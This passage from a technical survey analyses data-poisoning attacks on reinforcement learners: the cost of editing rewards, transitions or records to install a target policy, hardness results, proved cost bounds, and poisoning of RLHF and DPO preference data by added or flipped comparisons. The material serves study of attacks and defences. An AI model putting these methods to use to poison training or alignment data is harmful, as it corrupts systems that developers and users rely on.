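Convexity returns if the attacker does not touch the rewards and transitions of the target actions. An agent that follows the target policy then meets only original rewards and transitions, so the value $\bar V(s)$ of each state under that policy is a constant that the attacker can compute in advance. With a margin on Q-values, the condition for every other action $a$ is

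$$\bar V(s)-R(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V(s')\;\ge\;\varepsilon.$$

The unknown probabilities now multiply constants, so the condition is linear. In the trip example, the second stage has only one action, so that action is part of the target policy. The second-stage probability stays at 0.9, and the attacker has to lower the first probability $p$ until $0.9p\le0.3$.

A margin on scores requires the Q-value gap to be at least $\varepsilon/\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the neighbouring policy spends in $s$. This share depends on the edited transitions, but Rakhsha and colleagues showed that $1/\mu(s)$ is linear in the edited probabilities. The coefficients are the discounted times the target policy takes to return to $s$ from each other state, which are constants too.

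Each condition involves the reward and transitions of a single state-action pair, and the total cost rises with the cost of each pair. The attacker can therefore minimise each pair's cost separately, which gives $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ independent problems. With 1,000 states and four actions, there are 3,000 small problems, which the attacker can solve in parallel.

If the attacker edits only the rewards of non-target actions, each part of the problem has an explicit solution: lower each of those rewards just enough for the target action to be better by $\varepsilon$. In the two-state example with "always move" as the target and $\varepsilon=1$, moving forever is worth 0 and staying once is worth 1, so the attacker lowers both rewards for staying from 1 to −1. The total change is 4, the same as the minimum without the restriction. In the ℓ2 norm the change is 2.83 instead of 2, and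 in ℓ∞ it is 2 instead of 1.

The restriction has a practical use against an agent that learns while it acts. The attacker can alter the feedback at each step but incurs a penalty for each alteration. If the target actions need altered feedback, these penalties continue for as long as the agent obeys; otherwise they arise only when it deviates. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that when the target actions need no altered feedback, the average penalty and the share of wrong actions both tend to zero against a learner whose total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of steps.

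Their simulations were consistent with this. The total cost of the unrestricted attack grew in proportion to how long it ran. Under the restricted attack, the average cost kept falling for UCRL, an algorithm with such a guarantee, but levelled off for a Q-learning agent that never stopped exploring, since each random action could add to the cost.

### What convexity saves in computing time

Rakhsha and colleagues timed the attacks on chains of different lengths, averaging five runs for each:

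| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 100 states | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.61 s | Exact |
| Rewards and transitions of non-target actions | 0.06 s | 1.27 s | Exact |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 126.97 s | Approximate |
| All rewards and transitions | 8.35 s | 273.20 s | Approximate |

At 100 states, the full joint attack took about 215 times as long as the restricted one. The slower methods still do not guarantee an optimum. To attack transitions alone, Rakhsha and colleagues generated a pool of altered processes in which the target policy scored better, solved the restricted problem from each, and kept the solution with the lowest objective value. For the full joint attack, they mixed the rewards-only and transitions-only solutions with the original process in various proportions and tried every combination. The running time therefore depends mainly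 on how many starting points the attacker tries, and is a poor guide to how long an exact solution would take.

One comparison in the earlier paper isolates the effect of the restriction, because the attacker edits only transitions in both cases. At 100 states, the approximate search took 157 seconds, and solving the restricted convex problem took 1.17 seconds.

With the extra time, the full joint attack could achieve a much lower cost than the rewards-only, transitions-only or restricted joint attack, both in the chain and in a navigation task with nine states. The size of this advantage depends on how the cost weights each kind of change, and Rakhsha and colleagues weighted a unit of reward change three times as heavily as a unit of probability change. The costs they found are upper bounds, so the true minimum for the joint attack may be even lower.

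### Next states in a file of records

An attacker who edits a file can only produce certain transition probabilities. The learner estimates them by counting, so with $n$ records of a state-action pair, every estimate is a multiple of $1/n$. Suppose the file holds ten records of the first stage of the trip, eight of them successes, and the attacker needs to lower the estimated probability of success to at most 0.333. The closest it can get without exceeding that is 0.3, which requires falsifying five records instead of the 4.67 that solve the continuous problem.

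Requiring whole-number counts makes even the restricted problem non-convex, because the average of two permitted counts may be a fraction. The difference is small for large files. The attacker can solve the continuous problem, round down the number of records for each next state, and assign the remaining records to the next state with the lowest value. This rounding can only make the wrong action less attractive, so the edit still works, and it redirects fewer than $|\mathcal S|-1$ additional records per pair. A pair with only one or two records gives the attacker far fewer options, because its estimated probabilities can take only a few values.

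Changing a recorded state or action complicates the formulas more, because it moves the record to a different state-action pair and so changes the number of records for both pairs. That number is the denominator of both the average reward and the estimated transition probabilities. In linear control the recorded states are real numbers, so this counting problem doesn't arise, but falsifying them leads to the products of unknowns that King and colleagues encountered.

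### A goal that several policies satisfy

An attacker may only want the agent to avoid certain actions, without caring exactly what it does instead. This makes the smallest successful change to the data much harder to find, although that change can't be larger than the one needed to force a particular acceptable behaviour, because more outcomes count as success.

For each acceptable policy, the rewards that make the agent adopt it form a convex set. An attacker who would accept any of several policies has to search the union of these sets, which is generally not convex. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, the first has a reward of 0, and the attacker wants either of the others to win by a margin of 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the other two actions succeed, and so do rewards of 0 and 1, but their average, 0.5 and 0.5, fails. The attacker can try each acceptable action when there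 is only one decision, but with 100 states and two acceptable actions in each, there are $2^{100}$ policies to try.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) proved in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general, unless P = NP. They studied a designer who changes the rewards as little as possible so that an agent avoids unsafe actions, but the mathematics is the same for an attacker. Under the changed rewards, every policy whose score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best must be admissible, meaning that it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits.

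The problem is hard even to approximate. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases with a minimum ℓ2 cost of at most $\xi$ from cases where it exceeds

$$\xi\,\sqrt{(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)^{1-p}}.$$

An efficient algorithm therefore cannot guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum, and the factor grows with the size of the problem.

The proof encodes a puzzle that is known to be NP-complete, the exact cover problem. The puzzle consists of $3k$ elements and a list of triples of them, and the question is whether $k$ of the triples contain every element exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues turn it into a decision process as follows:

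1. The agent starts by moving at random to one of the element states or to a special state.
2. In an element state, it can take a forbidden action or choose a triple that contains the element. To make the forbidden action unattractive enough, the designer has to place a bonus of about 1 on at least one of these triples.
3. In the special state, the forbidden action leads to a random triple. Its appeal grows with the total of all the bonuses, so the designer has to keep that total to about $k$.

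Bonuses on $k$ triples can serve all $3k$ elements only if no two of the triples overlap. If an exact cover exists, the designer adds $k$ bonuses of 1, a change with ℓ2 norm $\sqrt k$. If none exists, the designer has to change other rewards, and the construction contains so many copies of the states involved that the norm is far larger. A method that could tell whether a small change is enough would therefore determine whether an exact cover exists.

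The difficulty comes from bonuses that several states share. Specifying which triple the agent should choose in each element state would fix the policy and make the problem convex again. The policy was also unspecified in Zhang and Parkes's earlier hardness proof, where the teacher wants the most valuable behaviour achievable within a budget.

Two kinds of open goal remain manageable. In the first, actions do not affect which state comes next, so the designer can treat each state separately. In each state, the admissible action with the highest original reward is the one that requires the smallest change to the rewards. For example, if a process has a single state, the best admissible action earns 3, two forbidden actions earn 5 and 2, and the margin is 1, the designer raises the 3 to 4.5, lowers the 5 to 3.5 and leaves the 2 unchanged.

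The second kind specifies what the agent does in every state that the target policy visits and leaves the other states open. The equation for an open state's optimal value contains a maximum over actions, but Banihashem and colleagues replace that equation with the inequalities $V(s)\ge Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$. Setting $V(s)$ too high doesn't help the attacker, because it only raises the apparent value of deviating from the target policy. The resulting program is convex, and its solution is a valid attack whose objective value exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. A completely specified policy is therefore sufficient for convexity but not necessary.

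For the general problem, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search that runs this convex program as a subroutine. The search starts from the admissible policy that performs best under the original rewards. It then forbids one of that policy's actions at a time, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps the change if it lowers the objective, which is the cost of the reward changes minus the policy's score under the original rewards.

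| Environment | Local search | Best-performing admissible policy | Admissible policy with a small Q-value loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path beside a cliff | 1.59 | 1.59 | 3.93 |
| Corridor with an action that others could hack | 3.82 | 14.96 | 5.00 |
| Grid with grass to avoid | 7.92 | 9.46 | 17.26 |

By construction, the search never does worse than its starting policy, and it did much better in two of the three environments. How far these results are from the optimum is unknown.

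### A limit on the number of edited records

An attacker may be able to alter only a few records without attracting attention, regardless of the size of each change. The number of edited records is not a convex function of the edits. In the two-state example, raising the reward for moving out of A from 0 to about 4.22 installs "always move" with a margin of 1 and changes one record. By symmetry, the same change to the reward for moving out of B works. The average of the two edits raises both rewards to about 2.11 and still installs the policy, but it changes two records, which exceeds a limit of one.

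The attacker can write such a limit with a yes-or-no variable $z_t$ for each record:

$$-Mz_t\le r_t-r_t^0\le Mz_t,\qquad\sum_t z_t\le k,\qquad z_t\in\{0,1\}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest change the attacker will consider and $k$ is the number of records that may change. If $z_t=0$, record $t$ keeps its original reward. Adding these constraints to the linear constraints of the tabular attack gives a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solvers can still find a global optimum and prove that it is optimal, by dividing the possibilities into groups and discarding those that cannot contain the best solution. In the worst case, their running time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables.

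Because the learner averages rewards, editing one record is enough to move a pair's average to any value, so the attacker only has to choose which pairs to edit. With 400 pairs, there are about 83 billion ways to choose five, compared with about $8\times10^{17}$ ways to choose five records from 10,000. For each choice of pairs, a linear program determines whether the attack works. A cap on the size of the rewards removes this shortcut, because the attacker may then need to edit several records for one pair.

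Minimising the ℓ1 cost is a common convex substitute for minimising the number of edits. It tends to leave many records unchanged, but it does not always find the fewest edits. In the two-state example, the minimum ℓ1 cost is 4, and every edit that attains it changes at least two records. The single edit of 4.22 has a slightly higher cost, so it is never a solution.

### Estimators that are not linear in the data

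If the learner uses the median instead of the mean, its estimate is no longer linear in the data. Suppose a pair has three records and the attacker needs a median reward of at least 1. Rewards of (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) all achieve this, but averaging the three files gives every record a reward of two thirds, so the median is too low. The attacker can instead choose which records to raise, but this is another set of yes-or-no decisions.

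Reward models fitted to human preferences are a more important case. Developers of language models often have no recorded rewards, so they show people two outputs, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is also an estimate-then-optimise procedure, because developers then train the language model to earn a high reward from the fitted model.

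Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analyse an attacker who adds false comparisons to such a dataset. The reward is a linear function of known features, with a parameter vector $\omega$. For each comparison, let $z_i$ be the features of the preferred output minus those of the rejected one, and let $w_i$ be the number of times the comparison appears. The learner fits $\omega$ by logistic regression, minimising

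$$\sum_i w_i\log\bigl(1+e^{-\omega^\top z_i}\bigr)+\frac\lambda2\|\omega\|^2.$$

The last term, with $\lambda>0$, penalises large parameters. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that identifies the fit:

$$\lambda\omega=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{z_i}{1+e^{\omega^\top z_i}}.$$

If the attacker has chosen a target parameter $\omega$ and a list of possible comparisons, the fractions are constants and the condition is linear in the weights $w_i$. Finding the smallest total weight is then a linear program, apart from the requirement that the weights be whole numbers. But many parameters produce the same policy, and an attacker who wants the best one must also treat $\omega$ as unknown. The weights then multiply a nonlinear function of $\omega$.

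With a single feature and $\lambda=1$, it takes about 3.7 copies of a comparison with $z=1$ to reach $\omega=1$, 16.8 to reach $\omega=2$ and 63.3 to reach $\omega=3$. Each further copy has less effect because the model already predicts the preference recorded in that comparison. By contrast, an average reward changes in proportion to the edit.

### How many false comparisons an attacker needs

Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker can design comparisons with any feature difference $z$. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because the attacker must be able to write a second response that differs from the first by a chosen amount in every feature. Under this assumption, the attacker can avoid the diminishing returns by choosing comparisons for which the model's prediction is still uncertain.

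Suppose there are no genuine comparisons. Multiplying the condition for the fit by $\omega$, and writing $x_i=\omega^\top z_i$, gives

$$\lambda\|\omega\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}$$

for $n$ added comparisons. No term on the right can exceed $\xi_{\max}\approx0.278$, the maximum of $x/(1+e^x)$. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/\xi_{\max}$ comparisons, and that number, rounded up, is enough if they are all identical and point in the direction of $\omega$. Reaching $\omega=3$ now takes 33 comparisons instead of 64. Nika and colleagues build on a 2016 result by Liu and Zhu about teaching logistic regression.

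This calculation also restores convexity in a special case. If the learner simply maximises the fitted reward, the parameters that make a given policy optimal with a fixed margin satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The attacker can minimise $\|\omega\|^2$ subject to these inequalities, which is a convex quadratic program, and then construct the comparisons. Nika and colleagues instead use an explicit parameter that meets the inequalities, and obtain the bound

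$$n\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\xi_{\max}\,\sigma_{\min}^2}\right\rceil.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of a matrix that compares the target's average features with those of its neighbours. When the features hardly distinguish some of these policies, $\sigma_{\min}$ is small and the bound is large.

When the learner also has genuine comparisons, the added ones must cancel the gradient of its objective on the genuine data, evaluated at the target parameter. The number needed is then no longer a convex function of $\omega$ in general. The theorem for this case mistakenly has the added comparisons point along $\omega$, which cancels the gradient only if $\omega$ and the gradient have the same direction. Pointing them along the gradient fixes the construction without increasing their number.

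The RLHF upper bounds on the number of false comparisons needed grow in proportion to $\bar n$, the number of genuine comparisons. One of them covers learners whose objective also penalises departures from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. For a single choice per prompt and a target parameter of length 1, this bound is about $7.2\,\bar n$ false comparisons. It proves that the attack is possible, but an attacker might need far fewer.

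Nika and colleagues also study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the policy's parameters $\theta$ to the comparisons. A penalty keeps these parameters close to the reference policy's parameters $\theta_\mu$. For DPO they prove a lower bound as well:

$$n\;\ge\;2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi_{\max}}\bigl(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\bigr)^2\right\rceil-\bar n,$$

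where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target and $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 5 and a negligible tolerance, the attacker needs at least 90 comparisons if there are no genuine ones. With 90 or more genuine comparisons, the bound falls to zero or below and rules nothing out.

From these results, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO's resistance to attack, relative to RLHF's, grows with the distance between the target and the reference policy. They prove that attacking DPO takes at least $\kappa$ times as many poisoned comparisons as attacking RLHF, where $\kappa$ is the lower bound for DPO divided by an upper bound for RLHF. This shows that DPO is harder to attack only when $\kappa$ exceeds 1. With 10,000 genuine comparisons, $\lambda=1$, a single choice per prompt and a reward parameter of length 1, that requires a distance of about 150. At shorter distances DPO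 may still be harder to attack, but the theorem does not prove it.

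## Proved bounds on the cost of the attack

A convex solver returns the minimum cost for one dataset, target policy and margin, but it doesn't show why that cost is low or high. For the tabular learner, Ma and colleagues proved lower and upper bounds on the minimum cost. Anyone with the original records can calculate both bounds without solving the attack problem.

### The gap the attacker has to close

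Let $Q^0$ be the table of optimal Q-values that the learner computes from the unaltered records. For a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and a margin $\varepsilon$, define

$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\max_{s}\Bigl[\max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^0(s,a)-Q^0(s,\pi^\dagger(s))+\varepsilon\Bigr]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The bracket measures how far the target action's Q-value falls short of the best alternative in state $s$, plus the margin, and $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is the largest such amount in any state. If it is zero, the target action already leads by $\varepsilon$ everywhere and the attacker has nothing to do.

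Write $T$ for the number of records, $n_{\min}$ for the smallest number of records of any state-action pair, and $C_\alpha$ for the minimum attack cost in the $\alpha$-norm. The theorem is

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}^{1/\alpha}\;\le\;C_\alpha\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the ℓ∞ norm the exponent $1/\alpha$ is zero, so the numbers of records drop out.

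### Proof of the bounds

The proof needs to consider only attacks that shift all the rewards of a state-action pair equally, since some optimal attack has this form. Spreading a change evenly never raises the cost because $|x|^\alpha$ is convex, so changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ with mean $m$ satisfy

$$n\,|m|^\alpha\le\sum_{i=1}^n|\delta_i|^\alpha.$$

The saving depends on the norm. Take a pair with 100 records whose average reward must move by 0.1:

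| Edit | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change each of the 100 rewards by 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change one reward by 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The proof also needs a link between changes in rewards and changes in Q-values. For two reward functions $R^0$ and $R'$ with the same transition probabilities, and their optimal Q-tables $Q^0$ and $Q'$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\|Q'-Q^0\|_\infty\;\le\;\|R'-R^0\|_\infty\;\le\;(1+\gamma)\,\|Q'-Q^0\|_\infty.$$

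The left-hand inequality holds because reward changes of at most $d$ move no Q-value by more than $d/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand one follows from writing each reward as its Q-value minus $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state. If no Q-value moves by more than $d$, neither does the value of any state, so no reward moves by more than $d+\gamma d$.

The lower bound comes from the state where the target action falls furthest behind its best rival. The difference between their Q-values must change by at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, so at least one of the two must move by at least $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$. The average reward of some state-action pair must then move by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$. That pair has at least $n_{\min}$ records, and each of them shifts by that amount.

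To prove the upper bound, Ma and colleagues raise the Q-value of the target action in every state by $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$ and lower all the others by the same amount. The target action's Q-value is then at least $\varepsilon$ higher than any other action's in every state. Each Q-table corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can calculate the rewards that produce the new table. None of the $T$ rewards changes by more than $(1+\gamma)\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$.

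### The bounds in the two-state example

In the two-state example, staying is worth 10 and moving 9. With "always move" as the target and $\varepsilon=1$, $\Delta(\varepsilon)=10-9+1=2$. It is also 2 if the target is to move in A and stay in B, because the shortfall in A is the same. The bounds are therefore identical for the two targets, although the minimum costs are not:

| Norm | Lower bound | Minimum, always move | Minimum, move in A and stay in B | Upper bound |
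|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.815 | 3.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

With "always move", the construction in the proof gives Q-values of 10 for moving and 9 for staying. These come from exactly the swapped rewards that the solver found, so the construction is optimal here. The upper bound is nearly twice the minimum only because it allows each reward to change by 1.9, when each changes by 1.

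A different construction removes this slack for every dataset. Suppose the target policy is not already optimal. The attacker first raises the reward of each target action by exactly its shortfall, so that it ties for best and the value of every state stays the same. Lowering the rewards of all other actions by $\varepsilon$ then gives the target action its margin, again without changing any state's value. At this point every reward has changed by something between $-\varepsilon$ and the largest shortfall, a range of width $\Delta(\varepsilon)$. Adding a suitable constant to all rewards centres the range on zero and leaves the policy alone, so no reward changes by more than $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$. If the target is already optimal but leads by too little, the attacker can raise its rewards by $\Delta(\varepsilon)/2$ and lower the rest by the same amount. In both cases

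$$C_\alpha\le\tfrac12\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}.$$

For "always move" this gives 4, 2 and 1 in the three norms, which are the true minimums.

### Far-sighted learners

The upper bound of Ma and colleagues exceeds their lower bound by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{T}{n_{\min}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The first fraction is 3 when $\gamma=0.5$, 19 when $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 when $\gamma=0.99$. The second depends on coverage: with equal numbers of records for 400 state-action pairs, it multiplies the ratio by 400 in ℓ1 and by 20 in ℓ2. For a learner that plans far ahead in a sizeable problem, the two bounds give only a very rough estimate of the cost.

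Most of the dependence on $\gamma$ is unavoidable. As the margin shrinks towards zero in the two-state example, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ approaches 1 for both targets. The minimum ℓ∞ cost of "always move" approaches 0.5, half of $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, whatever the discount factor. For "move in A and stay in B" it approaches the lower bound, $(1-\gamma)/2$, or 0.05. An agent that stays in A collects the edited reward again at every step, so a small edit has a large effect. The attacker can't use future rewards in this way when the target is "always move", because raising the value of B relative to A makes moving from A more attractive and moving from B less attractive by the same amount. A formula that contains only $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ and $\gamma$ therefore can't give the minimum cost for both targets.

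A defender can still use the lower bound without knowing the attacker's target. If the best action in every state is worth at least $g$ more than the second-best, an edit that moves every average reward by less than $(1-\gamma)g/2$ cannot change the policy. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes a similar safe region for Q-learning, a set of falsified costs that can never produce the attacker's target policy.

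Both bounds are proportional to $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, which suggests widening the gaps between actions as a defence. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends this after analysing a Q-learning agent whose attacker can change each reward only up to a fixed limit. If that limit is small enough, the agent eventually learns the correct policy whatever the attacker does. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the gaps and the attack cost ten times as large, but the cost relative to the rewards stays the same. Rescaling therefore helps only against an attacker whose limit is fixed in absolute terms. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it leaves every gap unchanged.

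### Coverage and the amount of data

If a dataset grows by a factor of $k$ with the same averages and the same proportions of records, the best shift for each state-action pair stays the same and the total cost grows by a factor of exactly $k^{1/\alpha}$. A hundred times as much data multiplies the cost by 100 in ℓ1 and by 10 in ℓ2, and leaves it unchanged in ℓ∞. More data therefore protects the learner against an attacker with a fixed total budget, but not against one who can change every record slightly. For attacks on learners that collect data as they act, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead ask whether the total cost can grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

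A large dataset can still be easy to poison if its coverage is uneven. In the two-state example with 2,500 records for each state-action pair, forcing the policy "always move" with a margin of 1 costs at least 10,000 in ℓ1 and 100 in ℓ2. If there is only one record of moving out of A, the attacker can raise its reward by about 4.22 and leave the other 7,500 records unchanged, so the cost is at most about 4.22 in either norm.

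The lower bound reflects this danger through $n_{\min}$, but it also falls when the rare pair is irrelevant. Suppose the target is to move in A and stay in B, and the rare pair is moving out of B. The optimal attack never changes that pair's reward. Reducing the pair's records from 2,500 to one leaves the minimum ℓ2 cost at about 41 but lowers the bound from 5 to 0.1.

Researchers often report attack costs as a fraction of the size of the rewards, which can mislead. A reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues pointed out that adding a large constant to every reward changes this fraction but not the policy. In the two-state example, an ℓ2 cost of 2 is about 141% of the norm of the original rewards. With 100 added to every reward, the same attack is 1%. The reviewer suggested subtracting the mean reward before calculating the norm, which gives 200% with or without the added 100. $\Delta(\varepsilon)$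 avoids the problem because it depends only on differences between Q-values. The reviewer also noted that one very large edit can look small when many other rewards are unchanged, which is a reason to report the largest change as well.

### Using more of the problem's structure

Rakhsha and colleagues adapted the proof to obtain a lower bound that need not vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their argument uses the overlap between transitions,

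$$\beta=\min_{s,a,s',a'}\sum_x\min\bigl(P(x\mid s,a),\,P(x\mid s',a')\bigr),$$

which is the smallest probability mass that any two state-action pairs have in common. A change that raises all Q-values equally doesn't affect the agent's choices, so only differences between Q-values matter. When next states overlap, part of the future is the same for both actions and cancels out. Differences then shrink by a factor of at most $\gamma(1-\beta)$ per step instead of $\gamma$. For attacks on rewards alone, this replaces $1-\gamma$ in the lower bound with $1-\gamma+\gamma\beta$.

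Suppose every action has a 10% chance of returning the agent to one fixed starting state, so $\beta$ is at least 0.1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is then at least 0.109 instead of 0.01. In the two-state example, the transitions are deterministic and lead to different states, so $\beta=0$ and there is no improvement. For agents that maximise average reward, where $\gamma$ is effectively 1, the factor is just $\beta$, as Rakhsha and colleagues showed in their earlier paper.

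These bounds also measure the shortfall for an agent that follows the target policy after its first action, whereas $Q^0$ is the value for an agent that then acts optimally. If the target is to move in A and stay in B, moving from A at once is worth 9 and staying one step before moving is worth 9.1, so the shortfall is 0.1 instead of the 1 obtained from $Q^0$. An attacker who edits only non-target actions can lower the reward for staying in A by this shortfall plus the margin, 1.1 in total. This gives an upper bound of 1.1, which equals the true minimum in ℓ1, where the bound of Ma and colleagues is 7.6.

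This approach works well when the target differs from the original policy in only a few states, because the attacker changes only the records of actions that are too attractive. Neither upper bound is always better. For "always move", lowering only the rewards for staying requires a change of 2.83 in ℓ2 norm, compared with 2 for the centred construction.

The lower bound of Ma and colleagues is also weak because it depends on the largest shortfall but not on how many states have one. Wu and colleagues add up the shortfalls instead. For a single-step task, they proved that the minimum ℓ1 cost is at least this sum times the smallest number of records for any pair, and at most the sum times the largest number. The two bounds are equal when every pair has the same number of records.

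In an example with 100 states, two actions per state, 100 records of every state-action pair, and a shortfall of 1.1 (including the margin) in every state, the minimum cost is $100\times100\times1.1=11{,}000$. With $\gamma=0$, which makes the learner ignore everything after one step, Ma and colleagues' lower bound is 55 and their upper bound is 11,000.

Such sums are harder to justify for longer tasks, because an attacker can change an early choice by editing a later reward. The only lower bound Wu and colleagues could prove for every task is the cost of attacking its final step. They could add up the costs of all steps only when the learner is so uncertain about the transitions that it cannot rule out that all next states are equally likely.

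The cost can be far higher when several learners share the dataset, because the attacker wants each learner's target action to be best whatever the other learners do. With $N$ learners and $A$ actions each, every learner's target action must be best against all $A^{N-1}$ combinations of the others' actions. In the datasets least favourable to the attacker, it falls short against every combination, and the attacker has to close all the shortfalls. With ten learners and two actions each, there are 5,120 in each state, compared with one for a single learner.

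### Flipped preference labels

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, proved bounds on the cost of poisoning reward models fitted to human preferences. Their attacker is an annotator who can change which of two outputs is marked as better but not the outputs themselves. Nika and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker add new comparisons.

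As before, the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two outputs in comparison $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the probability that annotators prefer the first. Without a penalty on large parameters, logistic regression chooses $\omega$ so that

$$\sum_i\theta_i z_i=\sum_i\frac{z_i}{1+e^{-\omega^\top z_i}}.$$

The labels affect the fit only through the sum on the left. So an attacker who has changes $\delta_i$ that work can replace them with the smallest changes $\zeta_i$ that satisfy $\sum_i\zeta_iz_i=\sum_i\delta_iz_i$ and keep every probability between 0 and 1. Finding the $\zeta_i$ is a convex program, and a linear program if their size is measured in the ℓ1 norm.

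To bound its minimum, split the vector $\delta$ into a part $p$ that affects the fit and a perpendicular part that does not. Every permitted $\zeta$ has the same $p$, so the inner product of $\zeta$ and $p$ is $\|p\|_2^2$. That product is at most $\|\zeta\|\,\|p\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm (ℓ∞ when the cost is ℓ1). Hence

$$\|\zeta\|\ge\frac{\|p\|_2^2}{\|p\|_*}.$$

If applying $p$ keeps all probabilities between 0 and 1, the attacker can use $p$ itself, so $\|p\|$ is an upper bound. In the ℓ2 norm, the two bounds are then equal.

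For example, suppose four comparisons have the same feature difference, and an attack raises the first probability by 0.8 and lowers the last by 0.4. Its ℓ1 cost is 1.2. Raising all four by 0.1 has the same effect on the reward model and an ℓ1 cost of 0.4, provided that none of them exceeds 1. The lower bound is $0.04/0.1=0.4$, so this is the smallest possible ℓ1 cost. As with repeated records of one state-action pair, the edit with the smallest ℓ2 cost spreads the change evenly across comparisons with identical features.

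The possible saving is greatest when there are many more comparisons than features. With 10,000 comparisons and 100 features, on average only 1% of the squared length of a random change lies in the part that affects the learned reward model, so the attacker could cut the change's ℓ2 cost to about a tenth. Kusaka and colleagues' guarantees assume that the attacker can adjust probabilities continuously and that the learner fits the expected labels. But real annotators give one answer or the other, so with five annotations per comparison, the recorded share of preferences can move only in steps of 0.2. An attacker who needs a change of 0.1 has to round it and may miss the target reward model.

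## When theory rules out a cheap attack

An attacker who can edit a tabular learner's whole file of rewards can make it adopt any policy. Yet Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues proved that some environments are intrinsically robust to a given target policy, meaning that no cheap attack succeeds. The two results are compatible because they concern different learners and answer different questions:

| | Any policy can be installed | Some targets are intrinsically robust |
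|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate average for each state-action pair | One linear function of features that actions share |
| Data | A fixed file | New records in every episode |
| Altered rewards | Any real numbers | Limited in size |
| Question | Does any edit work? | Can the total change grow more slowly than the number of episodes? |

An attack is cheap here if its total cost grows more slowly than the amount of data. Most batch attacks are not cheap, even when they succeed, because their ℓ1 cost grows in proportion to the dataset. An attacker can do better against a learner that is still collecting data, because once it mostly avoids the penalised actions, it produces few new records that need altering.

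### Actions that share features

In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ known numbers, called features. The expected reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$, where $\theta_h$ is a list of unknown weights. The transition probabilities are linear in the same features. The learner uses the same weights for all actions at a given step, so a reward recorded for one action can change its estimates for the others. A tabular MDP is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, so no two pairs share a weight.

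Consider a task with one step and three actions. The target action has features (0.5, 0.5), and its two rivals have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whatever the weights are, the target's reward is the average of the rivals' rewards. It therefore cannot exceed both, and an attacker can achieve at best a three-way tie.

This also protects a batch learner with a linear reward model, however large the attacker's edits are. Any edited dataset leads the learner to a pair of weights under which the target is at best tied. A tabular learner with the same records would compute three separate averages, and the attacker could lower two of them.

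A small change to the features removes the obstacle. Suppose the target has features (0.6, 0.6) and the true weights are (1, 0.5). An attacker who wants to leave the target's reward alone can report rewards generated by the weights (0.75, 0.75):

| Action | Features | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First rival | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second rival | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 |

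The attacker raises the second rival's reward because the target's unaltered reward fixes the sum of the two weights at 1.5, so lowering one weight means raising the other. Equal weights give the largest margin, which is one sixth of the target's reward, or 0.15 here. The margin is positive whenever the target's reward is positive.

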